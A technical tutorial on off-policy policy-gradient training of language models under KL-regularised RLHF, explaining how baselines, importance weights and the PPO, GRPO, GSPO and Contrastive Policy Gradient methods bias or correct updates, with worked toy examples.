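# Off-policy learning in KL-regularised reinforcement learning from human feedback: bias, variance and baselines

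## The objective, the gradient and the source of the samples

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model answers a prompt, a reward model rates the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's parameters to make highly rated answers more probable. The theory behind this update assumes that the current version of the model wrote each answer, which is called on-policy sampling. In practice, learning is often off-policy, because the answers come from an earlier version of the model, a different model or people. The usual update can then move the parameters in the wrong direction.

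### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers until it can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two responses is better, and use them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts a score for a response. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the system repeatedly takes a prompt x from a dataset, samples one or more responses y from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and slightly changes the language model's parameters. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this method as the standard in 2022, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

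This setting is simpler than reinforcement learning for robots or games because a whole response counts as one action with one score, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. The language model is the policy π, which defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y for each prompt x. When the prompt is fixed, we can omit x from the notation.

The score can come from an automatic check instead of human preferences. Since 2025, many off-policy training experiments have used mathematics problems, where a program compares the final answer with the known one. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, mainly study a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares methods for stale samples on competition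 and school mathematics, including the AIME papers and the GSM8K word problems. These experiments are RLHF only in a loose sense, since no human expresses a preference, and they may miss problems specific to learned reward models. The gradient algebra is still the same, because it doesn't depend on where r(y) comes from.

### The objective and its optimum

A reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its score without limit ends up in regions where the score no longer means much. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen model that is usually the one from which the reinforcement learning started. The objective is

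J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses sampled from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, π_ref) is the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)); it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. Both terms are averages over π, so they merge into one:

J(π) = E_π[R_π(y)], with R_π(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

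R_π(y) is the regularised reward. It is lower than the unregularised reward when π makes the response y much more likely than π_ref does, and higher when π makes y less likely.

This objective has an exact solution. Define Z as the average of exp(r(y)/β) under the reference policy, and let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)), and substituting this into the regularised reward makes π_ref cancel:

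R_π(y) = β log Z − β log(π(y)/π*(y)).

Averaging over π then gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum, with value β log Z. Lambert derives the same policy in slightly more steps, as the first half of the derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

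Much of the literature calls the optimal value V* = β log Z the soft value of the prompt. Brantley and colleagues point out that one can estimate V* by sampling from the reference model alone, because Z is an average under π_ref. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model solves a problem with probability p, then V* = β log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)). For p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the soft value is about 0.41 and the optimal policy solves the problem about 65% of the time.

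The formula for R_π(y) also holds for each individual response. At π = π* the logarithm is zero for every y, so every response has the same regularised reward, V*. If a response's reward is above V*, π* makes it more probable than π_ref does, by just enough for the penalty term to cancel the excess. Responses with rewards below V* become less probable, and the term then adds enough to make up the shortfall. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, trace this to the shape of the objective. The penalty makes J strictly concave in the response distribution and keeps every response that π_ref can produce at positive probability, so the optimality condition is an equality for each of them. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and the other responses have lower rewards.

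This constancy requires deterministic transitions, as Cao and colleagues note. Appending a token to a text has only one result, but calling an unpredictable outside tool can have several, and the equality then holds only on average. The constancy also requires β above zero. Lambert observes that many reasoning projects have switched the KL penalty off entirely, so arguments that rest on a constant regularised reward do not apply to them.

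*Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy problem small enough to check all of this by hand. It has three possible responses, with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1, a KL coefficient β of 0.5 and a uniform reference policy. The exponentials exp(r/β) are e⁵, e⁴ and e², or roughly 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4. Dividing them by their sum gives π* ≈ (0.705, 0.260, 0.035), and the soft value is 0.5 × log(210.4/3) ≈ 2.125. At the optimum, the regularised reward is 2.5 − 0.5 × log(0.705 × 3) ≈ 2.125 for the first response and 1 − 0.5 × log(0.035 × 3), again about 2.125, for the third. Always giving the best response would yield a reward of 2.5 minus a KL penalty of 0.55, or 1.95, which is worse than the optimum and only a little better than the uniform policy's 1.83.

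### The policy gradient and the baseline

No one can compute π* directly for a real language model, because Z runs over every possible text. Training climbs J in small steps instead. The gradient, taken with respect to the model's parameters, comes from writing J as a sum over responses and applying the product rule:

∇J = Σ ∇π(y) R_π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇R_π(y).

In the first sum, ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples. The vector ∇log π(y) is the score of the response: the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest. In the second sum, R_π depends on the parameters only through −β log π(y), so the sum equals −β times the average score. That average is zero:

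E_π[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always add up to one, so pushing some up must push others down by the same total. What remains is the policy gradient,

∇J = E_π[R_π(y) ∇log π(y)].

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates this average by sampling a response and multiplying its score by its reward, then takes a step in the resulting direction.

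Because E_π[∇log π(y)] = 0, we can subtract any number b from R_π(y) without changing the average gradient, provided that b does not depend on the sampled response. Such a number is called a baseline, and on-policy it affects only the noise. In the three-response example, let each response have one adjustable parameter, its logit, with a softmax turning the three logits into probabilities. At the uniform policy, the gradient for the first logit is 0.222. A one-sample estimate without a baseline has that average and a variance of 1.06. Subtracting the mean reward, 1.83, keeps the average the same and cuts the variance to 0.043, about a twenty-fifth. The variance is higher without a baseline because all three rewards are positive, so every sample pushes up the probability of the response drawn, even a bad one, and only averaging over many samples separates good responses from bad.

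In practice, the baseline is usually computed from the rewards of K responses sampled for the same prompt. Lambert describes the leave-one-out mean, which averages the rewards of the other K − 1 responses and is therefore independent of the response it adjusts. The plain group mean also includes that response's own reward. On-policy, this multiplies the expected update by (K − 1)/K without changing its direction, so a change in learning rate can compensate.

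### When another distribution supplies the samples

Now let the responses come from a behaviour policy µ, and leave the update rule as it was. The expected step becomes

g(b) = E_µ[(R_π(y) − b) ∇log π(y)].

Multiplying each term by an importance weight π(y)/µ(y) would restore the on-policy average, at a cost in noise. Without the weight, the argument for baselines fails at its first line, because µ(y) does not cancel the π(y) in the denominator of the score. As Flet-Berliac and colleagues state, the average score under µ is in general not zero. Since µ does not depend on the parameters of π, the gradient can move outside the average:

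E_µ[∇log π(y)] = ∇ E_µ[log π(y)] = −∇KL(µ, π).

The middle expression is the gradient of the log-likelihood that π assigns to µ's samples. Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way to make a model copy a set of texts, climbs exactly this quantity. So lowering the baseline by an amount δ gives

g(b − δ) = g(b) + δ ∇E_µ[log π(y)],

which is the old update plus δ times a step of imitation. Raising the baseline subtracts the imitation step and drives π away from whatever µ tends to produce. Reward plays no part in this extra term; it treats µ's worst response and µ's best response alike.

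*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same split for a loss built from a finite group of responses, and shows that with many responses the added term approaches the divergence from the older policy to the current one. Cao and colleagues derive the same split for the regularised reward. The policy π is the first argument of the objective's penalty, KL(π, π_ref), which penalises π for producing text that is unlikely under the reference model. It is the second argument of KL(µ, π), which the imitation term reduces and which penalises π for failing to produce what µ produces. The term that pulls π towards µ is minimised at π = µ, whereas the term that pushes π away has no minimum and, on its own, can keep lowering the log-likelihood of µ's samples without limit.

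The toy problem shows how large the effect can be. Flet-Berliac and colleagues pair their rewards with two data distributions, (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), and use them in training runs to compare several algorithms. Both distributions put most of their probability on the worst response. For a softmax over separate logits, the score of a response is a vector with a one in that response's position and zeros elsewhere, minus the vector of current probabilities, as Yao and colleagues note in their own example. Its average under µ is therefore µ − π. If µ is the first data distribution and π is uniform, this average is (−0.233, −0.133, 0.367), and the expected first step is as follows.

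| Samples from | Baseline | Response 1 (reward 2.5) | Response 2 (reward 2) | Response 3 (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | any | +0.222 | +0.056 | −0.278 |
| µ | 0 | −0.200 | −0.050 | +0.250 |
| µ | 1.35 | +0.115 | +0.130 | −0.245 |
| µ | 2.125 | +0.296 | +0.233 | −0.529 |

With no baseline, the step has every sign wrong and happens to point exactly opposite to the true gradient, at nine-tenths of its length. The worst response has a positive reward and makes up seven in ten samples, so it receives most of the upward pushes. A baseline of 1.35, the mean reward under µ, corrects the signs but favours the second response over the first, because µ samples it twice as often. A baseline of 2.125, the soft value, corrects both the signs and the order. In this example, no constant baseline makes the step from µ point along the true gradient.

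The baseline, which on-policy theory treats only as a way to control variance, changes both the course of off-policy learning and the final policy, as Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the baseline critical to off-policy performance in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*.

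### Where off-policy samples come from

Much of the mismatch is deliberate. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so a training system commonly takes one to four gradient steps on each batch, according to Lambert. The first step is on-policy, but any later steps use responses generated by an earlier version of the model.

Asynchronous systems run generation and training at the same time on separate processors. A reasoning model may generate 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more for one answer, and waiting for the slowest answer in a batch leaves most of the hardware idle. Scoring can also be slow. Arnal and colleagues mention code generation, web agents and human feedback, where a reward may take minutes or hours to arrive. Even a synchronous system is not perfectly on-policy, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model use different numerical routines,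 so identical parameters can yield slightly different probabilities.

A replay buffer, a store of past responses from which the trainer draws again, makes the samples older still. The extreme case is a fixed dataset, which stays the same however much the model changes. Its responses may come from people or from other models. People wrote the summaries in the Reddit collection on which Flet-Berliac and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model. Lambert reports that in the preference data for the open model Olmo 3, the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of that size. When a checkpoint generated the text, that checkpoint can be used to compute µ(y), the text's probability. For text written by people, µ(y) is unknown, so methods that need the ratio π/µ cannot be used.

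The reference policy π_ref is part of the objective, so replacing it changes the optimum π*. The behaviour policy µ only supplies data, and replacing it changes the update but not the optimum. The two are easy to confuse because both are often older copies of the model in training, and all three may be identical at the first step of a run. In the toy problem, π_ref is uniform for both datasets. Lambert warns about this confusion in code for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this kind of training, where the stored "old" log-probabilities come from the model that generated the batch and the reference model is used only for the KL penalty.

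### Unbiased, optimum-preserving, noisy

An update is unbiased if its average equals ∇J at the current policy, whatever that policy is. The updates in the table's three µ rows are all biased.

A weaker property is worth having when that one is out of reach. An update is optimum-preserving if its average is zero at π*, so that a policy which has reached the optimum stays there. Cao and colleagues call this consistency and stress that it is weaker than unbiasedness; the word has a different meaning in statistics, where a consistent estimate is one that approaches the truth as data accumulate. The constancy of the regularised reward makes the property easy to test for a plain update with a baseline. At π* every R_π(y) equals V*, so the whole expected step collapses to

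g(b) = (V* − b) E_µ[∇log π*(y)],

and imitation is all that is left. In the toy problem with µ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and no baseline, the step at the optimum is about (−1.29, −0.13, +1.41), a strong pull away from the right answer towards the data. With b = 2.125 it is zero, for this µ and for any other. The last row of the table is therefore the first step of an optimum-preserving update that is biased.

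The property also does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum, since an update that never changed the policy would preserve the optimum too. Without the property, though, a run that looks sensible can fail. Yao and colleagues give an example with no KL penalty. Three responses have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, the behaviour policy µ samples them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the baseline is the mean reward under µ, 0.58. The expected step on the three logits is (−0.174, 0.132, 0.042) at every policy. The second logit grows fastest, and the policy converges on the second-best response because the data contain it six times as often as the best one.

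Both properties concern averages, but a training run uses finite batches, so its updates are also noisy. Importance weights give an unbiased update in the toy problem. However, with the data distribution (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), the best response appears on average once in twenty samples, and near the optimum each appearance has a weight of 0.705/0.05, or about 14. A batch with none of these responses therefore produces a very different step from a batch with three. Real responses have thousands of tokens, and the weight of a whole response is the product of the ratios for each token.

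## Weighting old samples by probability ratios: PPO and GRPO

The mismatch between π and µ has an exact remedy. Multiply each response's term by its importance weight w(y) = π(y)/µ(y), and µ cancels out of the average:

E_µ[w(y) (R_π(y) − b) ∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) (R_π(y) − b) ∇log π(y) = ∇J.

The baseline again adds no bias, because it now multiplies E_µ[w(y) ∇log π(y)], which equals the on-policy average score, zero. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that b may even depend on the other responses to the same prompt, provided the sampler drew them independently. The leave-one-out mean therefore stays unbiased off-policy, and the group mean still only scales the expected step by (K − 1)/K. In the three-response example with µ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the weights at the uniform policy are 3.33, 1.67 and 0.48, and they make the expected step equal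 the true gradient whatever the baseline.

Weighting old samples this way has two conditions. First, µ must be able to produce every response that π can produce, because weights can't correct for responses that are never sampled. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw, breaks this condition. Second, we must know µ(y). Even when a model wrote the text, the recorded probabilities can be wrong. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) warn in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that top-p sampling can make the reported distribution differ from the one the token was drawn from.

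### What the weights cost

Under µ the weights average one, so their variance is the second moment E_µ[w²] minus one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the damage to a batch of B responses by its effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the batch size B when all weights are equal, and is near 1 when a single weight dominates. If the weights are weakly correlated with the gradients they multiply, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over ESS samples. As the batch grows, ESS/B approaches 1/E_µ[w²].

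Suppose that we mix the toy problem's two datasets in equal parts, so that µ = (0.075, 0.125, 0.8). At the optimum the three weights are about 9.4, 2.1 and 0.04, and the second moment is

0.705²/0.075 + 0.260²/0.125 + 0.035²/0.8 ≈ 7.2.

The effective sample size is then about 14% of the batch, or about nine responses out of 64, compared with 40% at the uniform policy. The estimate gets noisier as training succeeds because the policy moves towards responses that are rare in the data.

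Length makes this far worse, because the ratios of a response's T tokens multiply:

w(y) = ρ_1 ρ_2 ⋯ ρ_T, with ρ_t = π(y_t | y_<t)/µ(y_t | y_<t),

where y_<t is the prefix, the text before token t. Suppose that after every prefix the second moment of ρ_t is 1.01, which means that the ratio typically strays from one by about 10%. Averaging ρ_T² over the last token gives a factor of 1.01 whatever came before it, averaging over the token before that gives another, and so on back to the first token. The result is

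E_µ[w²] = 1.01^T.

That is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens, so at 1,000 tokens it takes about 21,000 old responses to match the information in one fresh response. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding product for a divergence that varies by position, assuming independent ratios.

The mean weight is still one, but hardly any response has a weight close to one. If the logarithms of the token ratios are roughly normal, the median weight at 1,000 tokens is about 0.007, and about one response in a thousand has a weight above 100. Most batches contain no such response, and the occasional batch that does produces a very large update in that response's direction.

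Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. They capped each response's weight at 8, which had delayed collapse longest in their tests of caps and masks. The effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the sampling model and the trained model shot up and accuracy dropped sharply. This order fits their explanation that noisy updates cause the collapse, but a policy that drifts for any other reason would also lower the effective sample size.

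### PPO: clip the ratio of each token

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) as a way to take several gradient steps on each batch of experience. The experience came from simulated robots and Atari games, and PPO was applied to language models later. PPO gives each action, which here is a token, its own ratio ρ_t and its own advantage A_t. The advantage estimates how much better the outcome will be after this token than it would be on average from the same prefix. A second trained network, the value function, estimates this average.

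Without clipping, the objective for one token is ρ_t A_t. Since ∇ρ_t = ρ_t ∇log π(y_t | y_<t), its gradient is the token's score times its advantage, weighted by the ratio. PPO replaces this objective with

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t),

where clip moves any ratio outside the interval to its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, the four ways of being outside it work out as follows.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
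|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.7 × score |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 × score |

A token's gradient is zero when its probability ratio has moved more than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, because the minimum is then a constant. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains and can move it back. A token with a negative advantage therefore has no upper limit on its weight.

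On the first step after sampling, every ratio is one and the clip has no effect. On later steps, the clip removes the incentive to push a ratio further outside the interval, but the ratio can still leave the interval because updates for other tokens also change it. Schulman and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39.

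### GRPO: compare responses within a group

For a language model, the value function is usually another network about as large as the policy, and it has to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops this network. The sampler produces a group of responses to one prompt, and every token of response i gets the same advantage,

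A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. GRPO keeps PPO's token ratios and clipping, averages the clipped terms over the tokens of each response, and makes the KL penalty a separate term instead of part of the reward.

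Subtracting the group mean is harmless, as we saw, but dividing by the standard deviation σ changes the objective. With right-or-wrong rewards and a large group, the division multiplies the gradient by about 10 for a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, and by 2 for one that it solves half the time. It also rescales the reward but not the KL penalty, so the effective KL coefficient for each prompt is βσ. Even with fresh samples and an exact KL gradient, the update's stationary point is therefore not the optimum π* for the stated β. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, omits the division.

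The original GRPO experiment was barely off-policy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update after each round of sampling, so every ratio was one, apart from numerical differences, and clipping had no effect. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. This result supports the group baseline, but it is not evidence that GRPO works with old samples.

### What token ratios and clipping leave out

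A token ratio corrects the choice of a token after a given prefix, but the prefix and the rest of the response are still sampled from µ.

Consider responses with two steps, choosing method A or B and then carrying it out. When µ generated the data, A led to a correct answer 20% of the time and B 50% of the time. The policy has since learned to carry out A correctly 80% of the time, while B still works 50% of the time, and the policy picks each method equally often. The true gradient for the logit of A is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.65) = +0.075. Token ratios reweight the choice of method, but the rewards for A still reflect µ's 20% success rate, so the expected step is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.35) = −0.075 and training would discourage the better method. The full response weight corrects this by counting each successful use of A four times as heavily and each failed use a quarter as heavily.

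A policy rarely changes that much between two batches, and the error is small when the change is small. Han and Hu show that token ratios give an unbiased gradient of a surrogate objective, the linear approximation to expected reward around the sampling policy. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *VESPO* by expanding the product of ratios. To first order, the full weight pairs the change at every position with the score at every position, giving T² terms for T tokens. Token weighting keeps only the T terms where the two positions are the same.

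Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that weights token t by the product of the ratios up to and including t. The later ratios average one and, if the true advantage at t is used, add only noise, so dropping them lowers the variance without biasing the gradient. But in their experiments they apply the reward of the finished response to every token, as GRPO does. That reward depends on the later tokens, which were sampled from µ, so dropping their ratios leaves a bias. In the two-method example, the product up to the first token is the first token's ratio, and the step for A is again −0.075. The method still had the best average score in their comparison with GRPO and GSPO on mathematics problems, on models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, so the remaining bias may matter less in practice than a better correction for the prefix.

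Clipping introduces its own bias. In the earlier example, µ = (0.075, 0.125, 0.8). If each of the three responses is one token and π is uniform, the ratios are 4.4, 2.7 and 0.42. With the mean reward under µ, 1.24, as the baseline, the first two responses have positive advantages and ratios above 1.2, and the third has a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.8. PPO's clip removes all three terms, so the expected step is exactly zero, although the uniform policy is far from the optimum and the true gradient is not zero. PPO's designers intended something like this, because the remedy is to collect a new batch, but that is impossible with a fixed dataset.

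Truncation is milder. It replaces w with min(w, c), so a response whose weight exceeds the cap c still contributes a gradient, but with weight c. This discards max(w − c, 0), the part of the weight above the cap. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016) describes ACER, an algorithm for games and robot control that uses the truncated weight for stored samples and adds the missing part back as a separate correction term. Averaging that term over actions from the current policy takes little computation when there are only a few actions to enumerate. For whole responses, it would require fresh samples from π, which off-policy training is meant to avoid.

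### Why the baseline matters again

The argument that freed the baseline needs the exact weight. Replace w with any altered weight φ(w), and lowering the baseline by δ adds

δ E_µ[φ(w) ∇log π(y)]

to the expected step. For truncation at c this average equals −E_µ[max(w − c, 0) ∇log π(y)], because the two parts of w must together give zero. It therefore pushes away from the responses whose weights were too large for the cap, which are the ones that π now favours much more than µ did. A low baseline turns this into a pull back towards the data.

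The effect is large enough to reverse a sign. The table gives the expected first step on the three logits, starting from the uniform policy, with µ = (0.075, 0.125, 0.8).

| Weights | Baseline | Response 1 (reward 2.5) | Response 2 (reward 2) | Response 3 (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | any | +0.222 | +0.056 | −0.278 |
| capped at 2 | 0 | −0.028 | +0.097 | −0.069 |
| capped at 2 | 1.24 | +0.089 | +0.090 | −0.179 |
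| capped at 2 | 2.125 | +0.173 | +0.085 | −0.258 |

Without a baseline, the cap makes the best response less likely. Using the mean reward under µ as the baseline restores the sign, and using the soft value, 2.125, restores both the sign and the order. At the optimum, where every regularised reward equals V*, the expected step is (V* − b) E_µ[φ(w) ∇log π*(y)]. With exact weights, the expectation is zero, so the step vanishes for any b. With capped weights, the step generally vanishes only if b = V*, as it does with no weights. Exact sequence weights are one of only two general ways to make the update preserve the optimum (proved in a later section).

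In experiments, Le Roux and colleagues found that truncated importance sampling was more sensitive than their own method to the choice of baseline and the composition of the dataset. In PPO and GRPO, the baseline also affects clipping. The sign of a response's advantage determines which end of the clipping interval applies, so moving the baseline past the response's reward switches to the other end.

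Han and Hu suggest that the update should instead estimate the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, E_µ[R φ(w) ∇log π] − E_µ[R] E_µ[φ(w) ∇log π]. This covariance equals the policy gradient when the weights are exact, and adding a constant to every reward does not change it. With one weight per response, subtracting the group's mean reward gives an unbiased estimate of the covariance, up to the usual constant factor. With altered token weights it generally does not, so they recommend score centering, which subtracts the average weighted score at each prefix. A trainer can calculate that average because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

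Li and colleagues explain why the group mean is too coarse a baseline for individual tokens. Subtracting it makes the average advantage over a prompt zero, but the expected advantage after a particular prefix can still be positive if the text is on its way to a correct answer, or negative if it already contains an error. Each prefix then has its own imitation term, which is strongest where there is most to learn. In one test, they trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic game, using only responses from the initial model.

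| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.2% |
| On-policy training | 46.5% |
| No correction | 0.2% |
| Token ratios capped at 2 | 20.9% |
| Score centering alone | 12.2% |
| Capped ratios with centering | 32.0% |

Centering thus recovered part of the performance lost to the cap. The runs were short and used a very small model, and even the best was well below on-policy training. PPO ended at 0%, but in this test its ratios compared the policy with the trainer's weights just before each batch, not with the model that wrote the responses. Clipping these ratios limits the size of a step but does not measure how old the data are.

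Effective sample size can also be computed from token ratios, but the result isn't comparable with the one for whole responses. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, compute it over all the tokens in a batch, so length alone does not lower it. With a second moment of 1.01 per token, it is 99% for tokens at any response length, but 0.005% for whole responses of 1,000 tokens. A high value for tokens therefore does not make sequence weights usable, though a drop can still be a useful warning. When Li and colleagues repeated their test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with capped token ratios began to depart from on-policy training at step 11, just as the effective sample size fell below one half.

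### GSPO: one ratio per response

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team returned to weighting whole responses. They argue that a reward for a whole response calls for a weight for the whole response, and that a token ratio cannot correct a distribution from which the sampler has drawn only one token. The second argument is too strong, because an importance-weighted estimate is unbiased even with one sample, and the number of samples affects only its noise. Their complaint about noise is better founded, since tokens in the same response get unequal weights and those weights have no upper limit when the advantage is negative.

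GSPO takes the response's full ratio to the power of one over its length,

s(y) = (π(y)/µ(y))^(1/T) = exp((1/T) Σ log ρ_t),

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It applies PPO's clip to s(y) and gives every token in the response the same weight. The root prevents the explosion with length, but s(y) is no longer the importance weight, so the correction is biased.

Shen and colleagues show that the bias depends on length. GSPO gives two responses the same weight if they have the same average log-ratio per token, even if one is ten times longer and its true weight is the tenth power of the other's. The effect of the clip also depends on length. Zheng and colleagues set its upper end at 1.0004, compared with 1.27 for the token ratios in their GRPO runs. A response of 1,000 tokens reaches 1.0004 when π has become about 1.5 times as likely as µ to write it, and a response of 10,000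 tokens reaches it when π has become about 55 times as likely. As T grows, the distribution to which GSPO's weights effectively correct the samples approaches µ, so in the limit they make no correction.

GSPO's clip limits are so narrow that the responses it keeps mostly have weights very close to one, so the weight itself can hardly matter. GSPO is therefore nearly an unweighted update that leaves out responses whose average ratio has moved too far. Yao and colleagues tested this by removing the weight and keeping the clip. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the training curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, as expected. They call this evidence preliminary.

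Zheng and colleagues report that GSPO trained the same Qwen3 model more steadily and efficiently than GRPO, even though it clipped about 100 times as large a share of the tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text had changed, which made the token ratios change sharply. GRPO needed a workaround that reused the old choices of experts, but GSPO did not.

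GSPO's advantage over GRPO shrinks as the samples get older. Shen and colleagues split each batch of responses into N parts for successive updates, so a larger N means older data. From N = 4 to N = 64, average accuracy on four mathematics tests fell from 59.9% to 47.6% for GSPO and from 54.0% to 48.6% for GRPO. GSPO was ahead up to N = 16 and slightly behind at 32 and 64.

They attribute part of this to length normalisation. As evidence, they added the normalisation to their own method, which smoothly reduces extreme sequence weights. Training collapsed after about 350 steps, but stayed stable without it. However, this test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the altered method also lost its protection against old samples. Taking the T-th root brings almost every weight close to one, which leaves their function almost nothing to reduce.

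### What current systems keep

PPO in its 2017 form and GRPO as first published are now mainly starting points. Much reasoning training uses no value function and keeps GRPO's group baseline. Several variants of the clip are still used, and Fakoor and colleagues compare them. DAPO sets different upper and lower limits for the token ratio. CISPO drops the lower limit, caps the ratio and treats it as a constant multiplier, so every token keeps a gradient. Fakoor and colleagues replace the fixed limits with a cap that adjusts with the batch's effective sample size.

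Systems that generate and train at the same time also cap the weights on old data or mask some of that data out. According to Huang and colleagues, LlamaRL and AReaL truncate importance weights, while IcePop discards tokens with extreme ratios. DeepSeek-V3.2 discards whole responses that have a negative advantage and a geometric-mean ratio beyond a threshold. Asynchronous training has also led to tempered and variance-controlled weights, which a later section covers.

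Researchers outside the Qwen team also use GSPO. *ACLArena* (2026) trains agents on a sequence of tasks, with GSPO as the only reinforcement learning algorithm in every stage. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training agents that search for information, builds on GSPO and keeps GRPO's group-normalised advantage.

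## Contrastive Policy Gradient: learning from a fixed dataset

The ratios in the previous section all require µ(y), which is unknown for human-written text and for datasets of uncertain origin. Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) needs neither µ(y) nor new samples. Flet-Berliac and colleagues at Cohere released it in June 2024 and revised the paper in January 2025. CoPG requires at least two responses to each prompt, along with each response's reward and its probabilities under π and π_ref.

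### A loss on pairs of responses

Take two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, drawn independently from distributions µ₁ and µ₂, which may be the same. Write h(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the log-ratio in the KL penalty. CoPG maximises the average over pairs of

ℓ(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′) − (β/2)(h(y) − h(y′))] × [h(y) − h(y′)].

If β were zero, this would be a weighted log-likelihood that pushes the better response up and the worse one down forever, in proportion to the reward gap. The β term sets a limit. Completing the square shows where it is:

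ℓ(y, y′) = (r(y) − r(y′))²/(2β) − (R_π(y) − R_π(y′))²/(2β).

The first term doesn't depend on π. Maximising ℓ is therefore the same as minimising the squared difference between the two regularised rewards, which makes CoPG a regression: it adjusts π until β(h(y) − h(y′)) matches the reward gap. The gradient for one pair is

∇ℓ = (R_π(y) − R_π(y′)) (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)).

The loss contains β/2 but its gradient contains β, because the penalty appears in both factors of ℓ and differentiating with the product rule doubles its coefficient. Writing β in the loss would therefore train the policy with a penalty of 2β. The sign is also easy to get wrong in code, because the original description presents ℓ as a loss to minimise but then applies gradient ascent to it. Implementations should maximise ℓ and minimise only the squared form.

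Each training step draws a batch of scored pairs from the dataset, computes the log-probabilities of both responses under π and π_ref, and obtains the gradient by automatic differentiation. The log-probabilities under π_ref never change, so the trainer can store them. Training requires no value network, and the policy generates responses only to check progress.

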